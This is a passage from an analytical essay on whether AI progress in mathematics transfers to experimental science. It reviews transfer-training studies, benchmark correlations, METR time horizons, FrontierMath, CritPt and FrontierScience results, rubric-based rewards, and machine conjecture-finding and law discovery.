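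One of ERA's tasks was to combine measurements of single cells from different experiments without mistaking differences between experiments for differences between cells. It found 40 methods that beat the best human-made ones on a public leaderboard. It also wrote 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which pools the work of many expert teams. For other tasks, it wrote expert-level software for analysing geographical data, predicting the activity of neurons in zebrafish and calculating difficult integrals. The baselines came from active research fields, so ERA is good evidence that the training and search methods that worked in mathematics can work on empirical data if somebody supplies a score.

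A model that scores well at predicting hospital admissions may not help explain why they rise or predict what would happen if the government changed its policy. *Autonomous Research Agents* makes the same distinction for systems that search for physical laws. An equation's success on held-out data shows that it predicts those data, but many other equations may fit them equally well.

In a large search, a program can also score well by luck. If 10,000 programs are equally good and their measured scores differ only by independent random errors, the top scorer will appear nearly four standard errors better than it is. Real programs in a search resemble one another, so the effect is smaller, but researchers still need data that weren't used in the search. In epidemiology, they may have to wait until next winter for them. Someone also had to collect the original data, since, as DeBardeleben observes,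 inference can't supply a measurement that nobody has made.

The mathematician Singh argues in *The Epistemological Asymmetry of Artificial Intelligence across Science and Mathematics* that scores of this kind give science an advantage over mathematics. A scientific model can be slightly better or worse, so a search can improve it a little at a time. A proof is either valid or not, and valid proofs are extremely rare among all possible sequences of symbols. Singh uses this difference to explain why AI had contributed to discoveries across the experimental sciences while comparable breakthroughs in mathematics remained rare.

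The mathematics results from May 2026 onward have made the second half of that comparison out of date. The unit-distance disproof alone would be hard to dismiss as a competition problem, and the Navier–Stokes theorem came with a Lean proof. Singh is right that valid proofs are rare, but this matters less if a model's guesses are far better than random and checking each one takes little computation. Developers can also create partial credit, which the kernel doesn't provide, as DeepMind did by giving AlphaProof easier variants of a problem.

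The other half of his comparison also needs qualification. Some of his examples of success in science, such as predicting protein structures, depended on large collections of existing measurements against which a computer could score each guess. They show that AI does well when its guesses can be scored against a good proxy, but they don't show that experiments are easy to learn from. Graded scores can also favour the wrong theory. According to Dwarkesh Patel, Copernicus's Sun-centred model made less accurate predictions than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one, though some historians consider them about equal. A system that made small improvements to whichever model predicted best could have spent a long time improving Ptolemy's.

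Singh's argument is strongest when the number of experiments is limited. A laboratory that can run only 20 needs to learn as much as possible from each, and a pass or fail alone is little to learn from a day's work. After a failed attempt, A-Lab also recorded which intermediate compounds had formed and used this information to rule out other recipes that would fail in the same way. According to Szymanski and colleagues, this could eliminate up to 80% of the possible recipes for a target. It helped A-Lab find better recipes for nine targets, including six for which its first attempts had produced none of the desired material.

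## Does skill in mathematics carry over to written science problems?

Checking a model's work by experiment is slow and error-prone, so developers would much prefer to train a model on mathematics and get a better scientist as a by-product. This should work if version (b) of the inference is right and one general reasoning ability drives both. The effect is easiest to test on written science problems, such as chemistry exam questions, because a model can answer them without a laboratory.

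One way to test for carryover is to train a model only on mathematics and see whether it improves at science. If it does, the mathematics training must have helped. Two studies from 2025 did roughly this, but with small models. Another way is to check whether the models with the best published mathematics scores also have the best science scores. Those scores cover the leading models of 2026, but they can't show causation.

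### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) began *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* by surveying more than 20 openly available models that developers had tuned for reasoning. They compared each model with its base model on mathematics, on other reasoning (science and medical questions, programming and planning), and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following formatting instructions.

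They summarized each comparison in a Transferability Index. If a model's score on a benchmark rises from 40% to 50%, its relative gain is (50 − 40)/40, or 0.25. Averaging these gains over the mathematics benchmarks gives Δ(math), and averaging them over the other reasoning benchmarks gives Δ(other). The index is

TI = 100 × Δ(other) / Δ(math).

An index of 50 means the model's relative gain outside mathematics was half its gain in mathematics, and a negative index means it got better at mathematics and worse at the rest. The researchers also calculated a similar index for tasks that need little reasoning.

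For most of the models that had become good at mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other subjects. Models tuned by reinforcement learning had consistently higher indices than models tuned by imitation, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions. But the models also differed in size, design and training data, so the survey can't establish that the training method caused the difference.

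The researchers therefore trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics problems alone. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. They trained another to imitate a larger model's solutions, after removing those with wrong answers.

| Benchmark | Subject | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
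|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| HeadQA | medicine | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| ACPBench | planning | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| IFEval | following instructions | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

The GPQA scores are the study's best evidence for (b). The benchmark has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so the 15-point rise means about 30 more correct answers. The model had practised no science problems. The standard error of a score on 198 questions is about 3.5 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the rise. But many of the physics and chemistry questions involve calculation, so part of the gain may come from better mathematics. The much smaller gain in medicine is consistent with this.

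Imitation raised the GPQA score nearly as much as reinforcement learning did, and the two copies' scores differ by less than four questions. The evidence favoring reinforcement learning comes from the other subjects, where the imitating copy became worse at programming and far worse at following instructions.

The index is a poor guide to how much skill carried over. Huan and colleagues report 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for imitation, but their own scores and formula give 83.9 and 85.7. The 68.6 may be a transcription error, since it is also the ACPBench score of the model trained by imitation. Nearly all of each index comes from ACPBench, where scores started very low and so the relative gains were very large. Without ACPBench, the index falls to 15 for reinforcement learning and about zero for imitation. On GPQA alone it is about 20 for each, which means relative gains in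 science were about a fifth of those in mathematics.

To find out why imitation did damage, Huan and colleagues compared each trained copy's words with those the base model was most likely to choose. When asked for a resignation email, the copy trained by imitation differed from the base model at 158 words or word fragments, many of them reasoning phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The copy trained by reinforcement learning differed at only 14. On this evidence, reinforcement learning changes how a model works through a problem but leaves most of its knowledge in place. That would help with a science question when the model has already learned the relevant facts, but practice in mathematics can't supply facts it never learned.

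### Which subjects help each other?

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, asked the same question about six subjects. They collected a training set called Guru, which covers mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (predicting what code will do without running it). For each subject, they trained a separate copy of a model on 3,000 problems. They trained another copy on all 18,000 problems, then tested every copy on every subject. They did this with two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and found much the same pattern in both.

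Training on other subjects made the model a good deal better at mathematics, programming and science. It improved at logic, simulation and table problems mainly when it trained on those subjects themselves. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the base model had read a great deal of mathematics, code and science before this training, so almost any practice in reasoning helped it use what it had read. They think it had to learn logic puzzles directly because it had seen far fewer of them.

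If they are right, what carried over was mostly better use of existing knowledge. One of their tests on competition mathematics fits this. The trained 7-billion-parameter model did better than its base model when each had a few attempts at a problem, but the base model caught up when both had 64. Training had made right answers more frequent without enabling the model to solve new problems. However, the larger model's base version never caught up with the trained one, and on logic puzzles both trained models solved problems that their base models didn't. Better recall therefore can't be the whole explanation.

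Training on other subjects helped with easier mathematics and programming benchmarks, but did much less for harder ones in the same subjects and almost nothing for the hardest tasks in the study. This makes it less likely that training on mathematics will produce research skill in another field, since research problems are harder than any of these tasks.

Training on harder mathematics isn't an obvious remedy. When the team trained a model on difficult mathematics problems instead of a mixture, its scores on competition problems rose by about six points, but its score on a basic programming test fell from 82% to 73%. The drop came suddenly, partway through training, so it may reflect an unstable run more than a real conflict between the subjects.

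Cheng and colleagues also compared their final models, trained on the whole Guru collection, with models from other groups. At the larger size, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained mainly on mathematics, scored 56% on GPQA, while the Guru model, whose training included science questions, scored 51%. On Zebra Puzzles, which involve working out from clues who lives in which house, the Guru model scored 45% and Open-Reasoner-Zero less than 1%. An ability that helps with graduate chemistry but not with these puzzles isn't very general. However, the puzzles award partial credit, so a score this close to zero suggests that the model may also have failed to give its answers in the required format.

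Both studies are old by this field's standards. Their models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters and could not have produced any of the research results of 2026. The studies show that training on mathematics can raise scores on written science questions, at least when the questions aren't too hard, but we can't infer from them how large the effect is in a model like GPT-6 Astra. We also couldn't measure it with GPQA, because Astra already scores 96% there.

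### Why do benchmark scores rise together?

For the strongest models, the evidence consists mostly of published scores, which tend to rise together. Psychologists found the same pattern in people long ago. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that in psychology "general intelligence" describes correlations between abilities, not just the number of abilities someone has. The evidence for a general factor is that, across many students, those who do better in one exam tend to do better in the others. One student doing well in every exam doesn't show this. The same analysis can be applied to AI by treating models as students and benchmarks as exams.

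A shared factor is a single number for each model that predicts much of its performance on every benchmark. In symbols, model *i*'s score on benchmark *j* is

*s*ᵢⱼ = *m*ⱼ + *w*ⱼ*g*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ,

where *m*ⱼ is the average score on that benchmark, *g*ᵢ is the model's level on the shared factor, *w*ⱼ is how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor, and *e*ᵢⱼ is whatever remains. A standard method, principal component analysis, chooses the values of *w* and *g* that leave as little as possible in the remainder.

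Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to dozens of benchmarks. One factor accounts for about half of the variation in scores. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, at 0.30 for GPQA, 0.28 for competition mathematics, 0.25 for the easier tiers of the FrontierMath benchmark and 0.23 for a test of software repairs. In a later analysis, Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same subject and 0.68 for pairs in different subjects. So models that are best at mathematics tend to be best at science questions, as (b) predicts.

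We could see the same pattern if (b) were false. Suppose a company adds new mathematics problems and unrelated chemistry problems to its training data every month. The mathematics problems raise its mathematics score by two points, and the chemistry problems raise its chemistry score by one. After two years, the scores of its 24 monthly models would be perfectly correlated, even though the mathematics problems had not raised the chemistry scores. Models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, and Epoch AI says this effect helps to explain the high correlations for FrontierMath.

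Epoch AI calls the two possibilities "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a contingent world, each ability requires separate work, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

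After removing the shared factor, Epoch AI found a hint of a second one. It is high for models that are good at operating software over many steps, and low for models that are good at vision and very hard mathematics. The models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and that hadn't also made its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI reads this as a little evidence for the contingent world, but the second factor is barely distinguishable from noise.

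Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one earlier analysis of language models found three and another found only one, and argues that the method works properly only if the tests cover nearly all the relevant abilities. None of the benchmarks with large weights in Epoch AI's analysis involves an experiment, so a strong shared factor among them doesn't show whether that factor includes laboratory skill.

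### Do other subjects follow at a steady distance?

In version (a) of the inference, science follows mathematics after a regular lag. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) allows a rough test. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Its researchers estimated horizons in several subjects from existing benchmark scores.

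In mid-2025, the horizons for graduate science questions, competition mathematics and programming were all between about 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months, so written science questions were keeping up with mathematics. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were about 50 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. This is consistent with a regular lag of about two years, since a horizon that doubles every four months takes about 23 months to grow 50-fold.

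Self-driving cars didn't fit the pattern, because the horizon for Tesla's system doubled only about every 20 months. If horizons in mathematics double every four months, the ratio between the two grows about fivefold each year, so the lag keeps growing. Driving was also the only case in METR's comparison that didn't come from a benchmark, and METR used a different method to measure it. One technology can't represent all physical work, but driving is the closest to running a laboratory of everything METR compared.

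METR acknowledges that benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. If (d) is right, METR's comparison mostly covers subjects where we should expect fast progress.

In August 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which mainly covers software, machine learning and computer security, still referred readers to the 2025 comparison for other subjects. The best models have become too capable for METR's own tests to measure well, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. The 2025 figures are therefore too old to show how far written science now lags behind mathematics.

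### FrontierMath, FrontierScience and CritPt

Newer benchmarks are more informative. Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When it appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6%. Epoch AI had corrected and shortened the set in the meantime, so the two scores aren't exactly comparable, but no correction could account for so large a rise.

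Scores on CritPt, a physics benchmark, started from nearly the same point. It contains about 70 unpublished problems like those a good graduate student might face at the start of a research project. Epoch AI notes that experts spent an average of more than 40 hours reviewing each problem, and that a program can check the answers, which may be numbers, formulas or short pieces of code. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark in September 2025, when the best model scored 5.7%, or about 10% with tools for writing code. The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro then reached 9.1%. On 28 November 2026, the best score in Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* was 35.7%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

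Within about 14 months of each benchmark's launch, models had solved almost all of FrontierMath's hardest tier but only about a third of CritPt. CritPt is highly mathematical and its answers are easy to check, so a lack of mathematical skill or of exact checking seems unlikely to explain the difference. One possible explanation is that a physicist has to choose a suitable approximation before calculating anything. Another is that the training method requires a large supply of problems as well as a verifier. AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal statements, and nobody can produce physics problems on that scale if each takes experts 40 hours to review.

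The CritPt scores probably understate what the models can do. Artificial Analysis gives the models no tools in this version of the test. Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, a system that organizes a model's work on a physics problem, raised Kimi K2.6's score from 8% to 21.4%. The benchmark's developers have also released a revised set of problems, so some of the original ones may have been faulty, and a model loses marks for a correct solution when the answer key is wrong. FrontierMath needed corrections too.

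OpenAI's science benchmark, FrontierScience, has two sets of written questions. According to OpenAI, 42 former olympiad medallists and national coaches wrote the olympiad set, and 45 scientists wrote the research set, where each question is a small research task in physics, chemistry or biology. *FrontierScience* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research questions. The Decoder reports a similar gap for other models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 71% and 18%.

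By May 2026 the gap had hardly narrowed. The best research score on Wizwand's third-party leaderboard *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research* was 33.4%, by ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro. That model scored 74% on the olympiad questions, below both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Wizwand's *Scientific olympiad problem solving on FrontierScience Olympiad*. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% on the olympiad questions but only 20% on the research questions. The best model at exam-style science was therefore not the best at research-style science, though OpenAI has published only 60 of the research questions, so a difference of eight points is about five questions.

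OpenAI also removed some FrontierScience questions that its own models could already answer, which slightly lowers those models' scores relative to others. This can't explain why every company's models do so much worse on research questions than on olympiad questions.

### What can a common rise support?

Companies train their leading models on mathematics, code and science together, so improvement in all three doesn't show that the gain in mathematics caused the gain in science. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and also describes "targeted training for professional environments". If Astra is better than its predecessor at both mathematics and chemistry, the gain in chemistry could have come from the gain in mathematics, from chemistry data or from something that improved both.

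We can reduce the effect of release dates by comparing successive models from the same company. The scores below come from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, except the CritPt scores, which come from AnotherWrapper's *CritPt* leaderboard, dated 21 October 2026.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | 83.0% | 97.6% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
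| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 21.4% | 52.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 96.0% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| GeneBench Pro | 32.3% | 37.1% | – | – |
| MedChemBench | 47.4% | 49.3% | – | – |
| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% | – | – |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 31.7% | – | – |

Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the FrontierMath score rose by almost 15 points. Scores on the three life-science and medicinal-chemistry benchmarks rose by between 0.4 and 4.8 points, and the CritPt score didn't rise. The GPQA score had little room to rise, but the other scores had plenty. If a single ability drove all of these scores, we would expect a model that scored near the maximum on FrontierMath to have gained more on the other benchmarks.

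Terminal-Bench Science is the exception, with a rise of 42 points. Artificial Analysis describes it as 70 research workflows from the life, physical, earth, mathematical and engineering sciences, which a model completes by typing commands into a computer. Each workflow has its own automatic tests. Anthropic's models suggest that the rise is not the transfer that (b) predicts. Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, have the same FrontierMath score, yet Fable 5.1 does far better on the scientific workflows. Something other than mathematics at this level must have improved, and skill in operating software is an obvious candidate.

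Two pairs of models are too few to refute (b), and other mathematics tests might have shown a difference between the two Claude models. But the pattern fits (d) better, because the largest gains in the table came on hard mathematics and on computer-based science with automatic tests. The CritPt results don't fit (d) well either, unless the shortage of training problems explains them.

A common rise in mathematics and written science can still support (b), because (b) doesn't require mathematics to be the cause. If one ability drives both, a mathematics score can help predict performance in written science without causing it. Even in Epoch AI's contingent world, a mathematics score could be a fair guide to a model's written science, as long as companies keep paying to improve both. It would be a poor guide wherever they stopped paying or couldn't get the data they needed. Experimental work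 is a likely place for this, since each new piece of data may take weeks to collect.

As a better test, Epoch AI proposes finding an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and checking whether scores on it still follow the general factor. This is hard because outsiders don't know what developers trained for.

### Training without an exact verifier

If skill in mathematics doesn't carry over far enough, developers can train models on science directly, but many scientific answers are too open-ended for a program to check. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) lists several substitutes for such checks that researchers have tried, including rewards based on a second model's judgment of the answer, written rubrics, and signals within the model itself.

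A rubric breaks a good answer into points. Suppose a question asks why the yield of a reaction fell when a chemist doubled the batch. The rubric might give four points for saying that the larger batch lost heat too slowly, three for naming the side reaction that heat speeds up, and three for proposing a way to check. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

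*r* = (*w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ),

where *w* is the number of points for a criterion and *c* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. FrontierScience grades its research questions with 10-point rubrics of this kind. A rubric gives partial credit, so a model can learn from an answer that is half right.

But an answer earns points only for what the rubric's author thought to include. An answer that listed heat, moisture, poor mixing and impurities as possible causes could earn the four points for heat without identifying which was responsible. An answer that also made up a measurement would lose no points if no criterion mentioned it. Artificial Analysis had this second problem in a benchmark of legal work, and now gives no credit to an answer that contains a serious fabrication, even if it meets every criterion. Training a model on the uncorrected scores would have rewarded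 those fabrications.

Guru shows that relying on a model judge can lead researchers to discard most of their questions, even when every question has a reference answer. For science, Cheng and colleagues used a judge with 1.5 billion parameters to decide whether an answer meant the same as the reference. They considered both the science questions and the judge noisier than those for other subjects, so they filtered the questions much more strictly. They kept 3,600 of about 232,000 science questions, or less than 2%, compared with about a third of the mathematics problems.

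Some of that filtering removed duplicates and questions that were too easy. The researchers also gave each question 16 times to a weak model and 16 times to a strong one. If the weak model did better, they threw the question out, because this usually meant that the reference answer was wrong and the weak model had memorized the same mistake. Training on such a question would reward the mistake. They also threw out any question that the strong model always got wrong, since it was probably ambiguous or mislabelled. This is a sensible way to clean data, but it would also remove correct questions that were too hard for existing models, which are the kind that could teach a model to do research.

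The benefit of this work is unclear. The smaller Guru model scored slightly higher on GPQA than its competitors, but the larger one scored lower than Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained mainly on mathematics with exact answers. The models' training also differed in other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of using a judge instead of an exact verifier. They do suggest that in 2025, training on a small set of judged science questions improved science scores no more than training on a lot of mathematics. Better judges may have changed this since, as DeepSeek's trained grader did for written proofs.

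### What a written question leaves out

A model that got full marks on FrontierScience would still have done little of what an experimental scientist does. According to Dataconomy, the benchmark uses tightly defined problems and doesn't test whether a model can form a new hypothesis. If a question has a marking scheme, someone has already worked out what a good answer contains.

Models do much worse on whole projects than on the separate steps. Ai2 (2026), a non-profit research institute, tested AI agents on scientific work and found that they did reasonably well at focused tasks such as searching the literature and running code, but much worse when they had to take a research idea through to the end, even though the work needed only a computer. METR similarly reports that agents score substantially lower on software tasks when their work is judged as a whole rather than by an algorithm.

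Written science problems also supply facts that somebody had to obtain. One of OpenAI's sample questions asks for the structures of five compounds. It states that one of them has two carbon atoms, no hydrogen and a molar mass of 300 grams per mole, and releases dinitrogen tetroxide when it breaks down in solution. Working out the structures from those clues takes chemical reasoning, and practice in mathematics may well help. To get the clues from an unlabelled flask, a chemist would have to purify the compound, decide which measurements to make, notice the gas and rule out a contaminant.

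## Do conjecture-finding and modelling transfer even if proof checking does not?

Besides proving stated theorems, mathematicians calculate examples, look for patterns, guess general rules, test them on awkward cases and revise their definitions when a rule fails. Experimental scientists treat their data in much the same way. So someone who accepts that an experiment is a poor substitute for a proof checker can still argue that AI systems are learning scientific habits from mathematics.

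The philosopher Imre Lakatos described these habits in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), which is set in an imaginary classroom. The pupils are discussing polyhedra, solids with flat faces. If a polyhedron has *V* corners, *E* edges and *F* faces, it seems that

*V* − *E* + *F* = 2.

For a cube, this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher presents a proof that begins by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat, as if it were rubber. A pupil then suggests a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which the sum is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

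The class could refuse to call the hollow cube a polyhedron, or restrict the theorem to cases that look safe. Lakatos thought it more fruitful to find the step of the proof that fails for the hollow cube. The cube's surface is in two separate pieces, so the whole surface can't be stretched flat after one face is removed. If mathematicians make that step a condition of the theorem, they get a better theorem and a new concept, a polyhedron whose surface can be stretched flat once a face is removed. Lean couldn't suggest this concept, though it could check the final theorem.

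Yang-Hui He, in *AI-driven research in pure mathematics and theoretical physics*, also says that mathematicians' papers are "written backwards". They start with definitions and end with the proof, although the work began with months of doodling and failed guesses. At 16, Carl Friedrich Gauss guessed from tables of primes that there are about *x*/ln *x* primes up to *x*, which nobody proved until 1896. Yang-Hui He quotes Vladimir Arnold, who called mathematics "the part of physics where experiments are cheap". That remark supports the comparison with science, but the comparison may be flawed because experiments in the empirical sciences often cost more.

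### What conjecture machines have found

Computers have been used to propose conjectures for about 40 years. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz of the University of Houston wrote Graffiti, a program that generated conjectured inequalities about networks. One of its conjectures was that in any connected network, the average distance between two nodes is at most the size of the largest set of nodes with no links among them. In a chain of four nodes, for example, the average distance is about 1.67, and the largest such set has two nodes.

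Graffiti tested each guess on a stored collection of networks and discarded any that failed. This still left many true but dull statements. Fajtlowicz later made the program keep a conjecture only if, for at least one stored network, it gave a tighter bound than every conjecture already kept. Mathematicians chose what to work on from the remaining conjectures, and Fan Chung proved the conjecture about average distance in 1988. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (Burtsev, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of Graffiti's patterns later proved useful in chemistry.

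The Ramanujan Machine, published in 2021, searches for formulas for constants such as π and *e*. One of its finds was

*e* = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − 4/(7 − …)))).

The program calculates many expressions of this kind to high precision and reports those that match a constant. If dozens of digits agree, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But people choose the constants and the general form of the formulas, and a match doesn't show whether the formula is important.

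The 2021 work on knots, by Google DeepMind and two mathematicians, was closer to a collaboration. András Juhász and Marc Lackenby suspected that the geometry of a knot was related to its signature, a whole number that mathematicians calculate by algebra. A neural network trained on a large table of knots predicted the signature from geometric measurements far better than chance. The team then found that three of the measurements affected the prediction most. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured that it is close to twice the signature, with an error that depends on the knot's volume.

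They soon constructed knots that broke the conjecture, then added another geometric quantity to the bound and proved the revised version. This is very like what happened in Lakatos's classroom, but people did the refuting and revising. They learned from the network that there was a relationship and roughly where to look for it.

Murmurations are a pattern discovered in elliptic curves, which are equations such as *y*² = *x*³ + 1. The rank of a curve measures, roughly, how many independent infinite families of solutions in fractions it has. For each prime *p*, mathematicians can also count the solutions when they keep only remainders after division by *p*. Yang-Hui He and his collaborators found that a learning program could use these counts to predict the rank surprisingly well. To find out why, they looked inside the program, averaged the counts over many curves with the same rank, and plotted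 the result. The averages rose and fell in waves that reminded them of flocks of starlings.

| Case | What the program contributed | What people contributed | Who judged which conjecture mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti | inequalities that survived tests on stored networks | the quantities to compare, and the proofs | a rule removed redundant ones, then mathematicians chose |
| Ramanujan Machine | formulas that matched many digits | the constants, the type of formula, and most of the proofs | mathematicians |
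| Knots, 2021 | evidence of a relationship, and the measurements involved | the original hunch, the new quantity, the conjecture and its proof | the mathematicians on the team |
| Murmurations, 2022 | unexpectedly good predictions of rank | the explanation, the averages and the plot | the discoverers, then other number theorists |

Participants in a 2023 Cambridge workshop tried to define what a machine must do to make a mathematical discovery of its own. Yang-Hui He, one of the organizers, calls the result the Birch test. The machine must find the pattern without human intervention, state it as precisely as a human colleague would, and produce something substantial enough for experts to work on. When he wrote in 2024, nothing had passed all three parts. He thought the discovery of murmurations came closest, failing only because people had intervened. He helped discover them, so he isn't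 a neutral judge of their importance, but other number theorists have taken up the subject.

These cases support the comparison with science less than they seem to. All the programs searched exact data, such as a table of knots or the digits of *e*, which contained no measurement error and took almost no effort to extend. The objection about clean signals therefore applies to conjecture-finding too. A program that guesses formulas for *e* can reject a wrong one in a fraction of a second, whereas a biologist may need months to reject a wrong guess about a gene.

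A program can fail to find a pattern even in exact data. Yang-Hui He describes giving simple learning programs long strings of ones and zeros and asking them to predict the next digit. When the ones marked multiples of three, the programs soon predicted perfectly. When each digit depended on whether a number had an even or odd number of prime factors, he found it hard to get any program to do better than chance. A reliable pattern in that second kind of string could lead to a new approach to the Riemann hypothesis.

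### Can a machine tell which results matter?

The strong provers of 2026 may not be good at finding conjectures, because proving theorems may not teach a model to think like Lakatos's pupils. Klowden and Tao (2026) say in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that frontier models can solve difficult problems without the usual mathematical practice of testing special cases and generalizing from them. A correct proof from such a model is therefore weak evidence that it has the habits that usually lead people to a proof.

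They also describe the "smell" of an argument, the impression an experienced reader gets before checking the details. A proof smells good partly because it explains why the result holds and which step overcomes the main difficulty. Language models learn to produce text that resembles good human proofs, so this cue becomes less reliable. Lean can check whether the proof is valid, but readers also used smell to judge whether the method would be useful elsewhere.

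Burtsev and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that most machine-made conjectures are trivial, already known or false, and that experts still decide which to pursue. They think current systems lack the context that makes a question timely. Einstein, for example, arrived at special relativity because he noticed that classical mechanics and Maxwell's equations treated light in contradictory ways. They suggest that future systems could map what mathematicians know, look for gaps and bottlenecks, and make conjectures that would address them.

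The AI critic Gary Marcus writes in *Two critical updates re* that Terence Tao used a July 2026 lecture on AI and mathematics to distinguish solving open problems from building theory, and to warn of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces more true statements than people can use. Marcus says he has seen no evidence that GPT-6 Astra can build theory. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* cites similar criticism that AI systems for science tend to be biased in which problems they choose, and that their ideas become less diverse when developers train them to please raters.

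These are mostly the opinions of experts who have used the systems, and nobody seems to have a good measurement to compare them with. They are plausible, though, because importance can't be checked quickly even in mathematics. It can take years to find out whether other people will build on a theorem. If version (d) of the inference is right and AI improves fastest where checking is easy, we should expect machine judgement of importance to lag in mathematics too, and we would then have no mathematical success to extrapolate from.

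Graffiti's rule for removing redundant conjectures shows that part of this judgement can be automated. A computer can check whether a statement adds anything to a list, but judging whether the list is about the right things is much harder.

### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Modelling means choosing the variables, assumptions and equations that represent a real system. A trained model can predict well without providing these. Mathematicians have met the same problem. Neural networks can calculate certain properties of geometric shapes with more than 99.9% accuracy, but nobody can extract a formula from them.

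*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on the orbits of simulated planets in many invented solar systems. Given a planet's path so far, the network predicted very accurately where the planet would go next, even in solar systems that weren't in its training data.

Newton's law explains all of these orbits. It says that the force between two bodies is

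*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. To find out whether the network had learned something equivalent, the researchers trained it a little further to output the forces on the planets. Then they used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The formula that fitted the network's forces wasn't Newton's. It was a strange expression with no physical meaning, and a different one appeared when they used a different sample of solar systems.

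The researchers concluded that the network had learned rules of thumb for its task instead of a general law. This is fair, but training rewarded the network only for predicting positions, which doesn't require a force law. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits accurately before Newton, without any formula for gravity. The network was also small and had not been trained on physics books. For these reasons, the experiment can't show that a model like Astra is unable to find laws, but it does show that accurate prediction isn't evidence of having found one. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to train an AI scientist by rewarding accurate predictions.

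Two benchmarks from 2025 test law discovery more directly. LLM-SRBench has 239 problems in which a system must find an equation from data. The equations are either familiar ones rewritten in unusual forms or newly invented, so that models can't simply recite them. The best system in the original paper found the correct equation 31.5% of the time.

NewtonBench gives a model a simulated world in which the designers have altered a law of physics, such as how quickly gravity weakens with distance. The model chooses its own experiments and then proposes a law. The strongest models of the time could often find simple laws, but did worse as the laws became more complicated or when the measurements contained even a little random error. Giving the better models a tool for running code could lower their scores, because they settled on a formula too early.

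Today's models would probably score higher on both. The sensitivity to noise matters more than the scores, because practice with exact mathematical data, such as the digits of *e*, would do little to correct it.

Predicting an experiment's result is a different skill, and models were good at it surprisingly early. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the effects in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, and at 0.90 for the experiments that hadn't been published and so couldn't have been in its training data.

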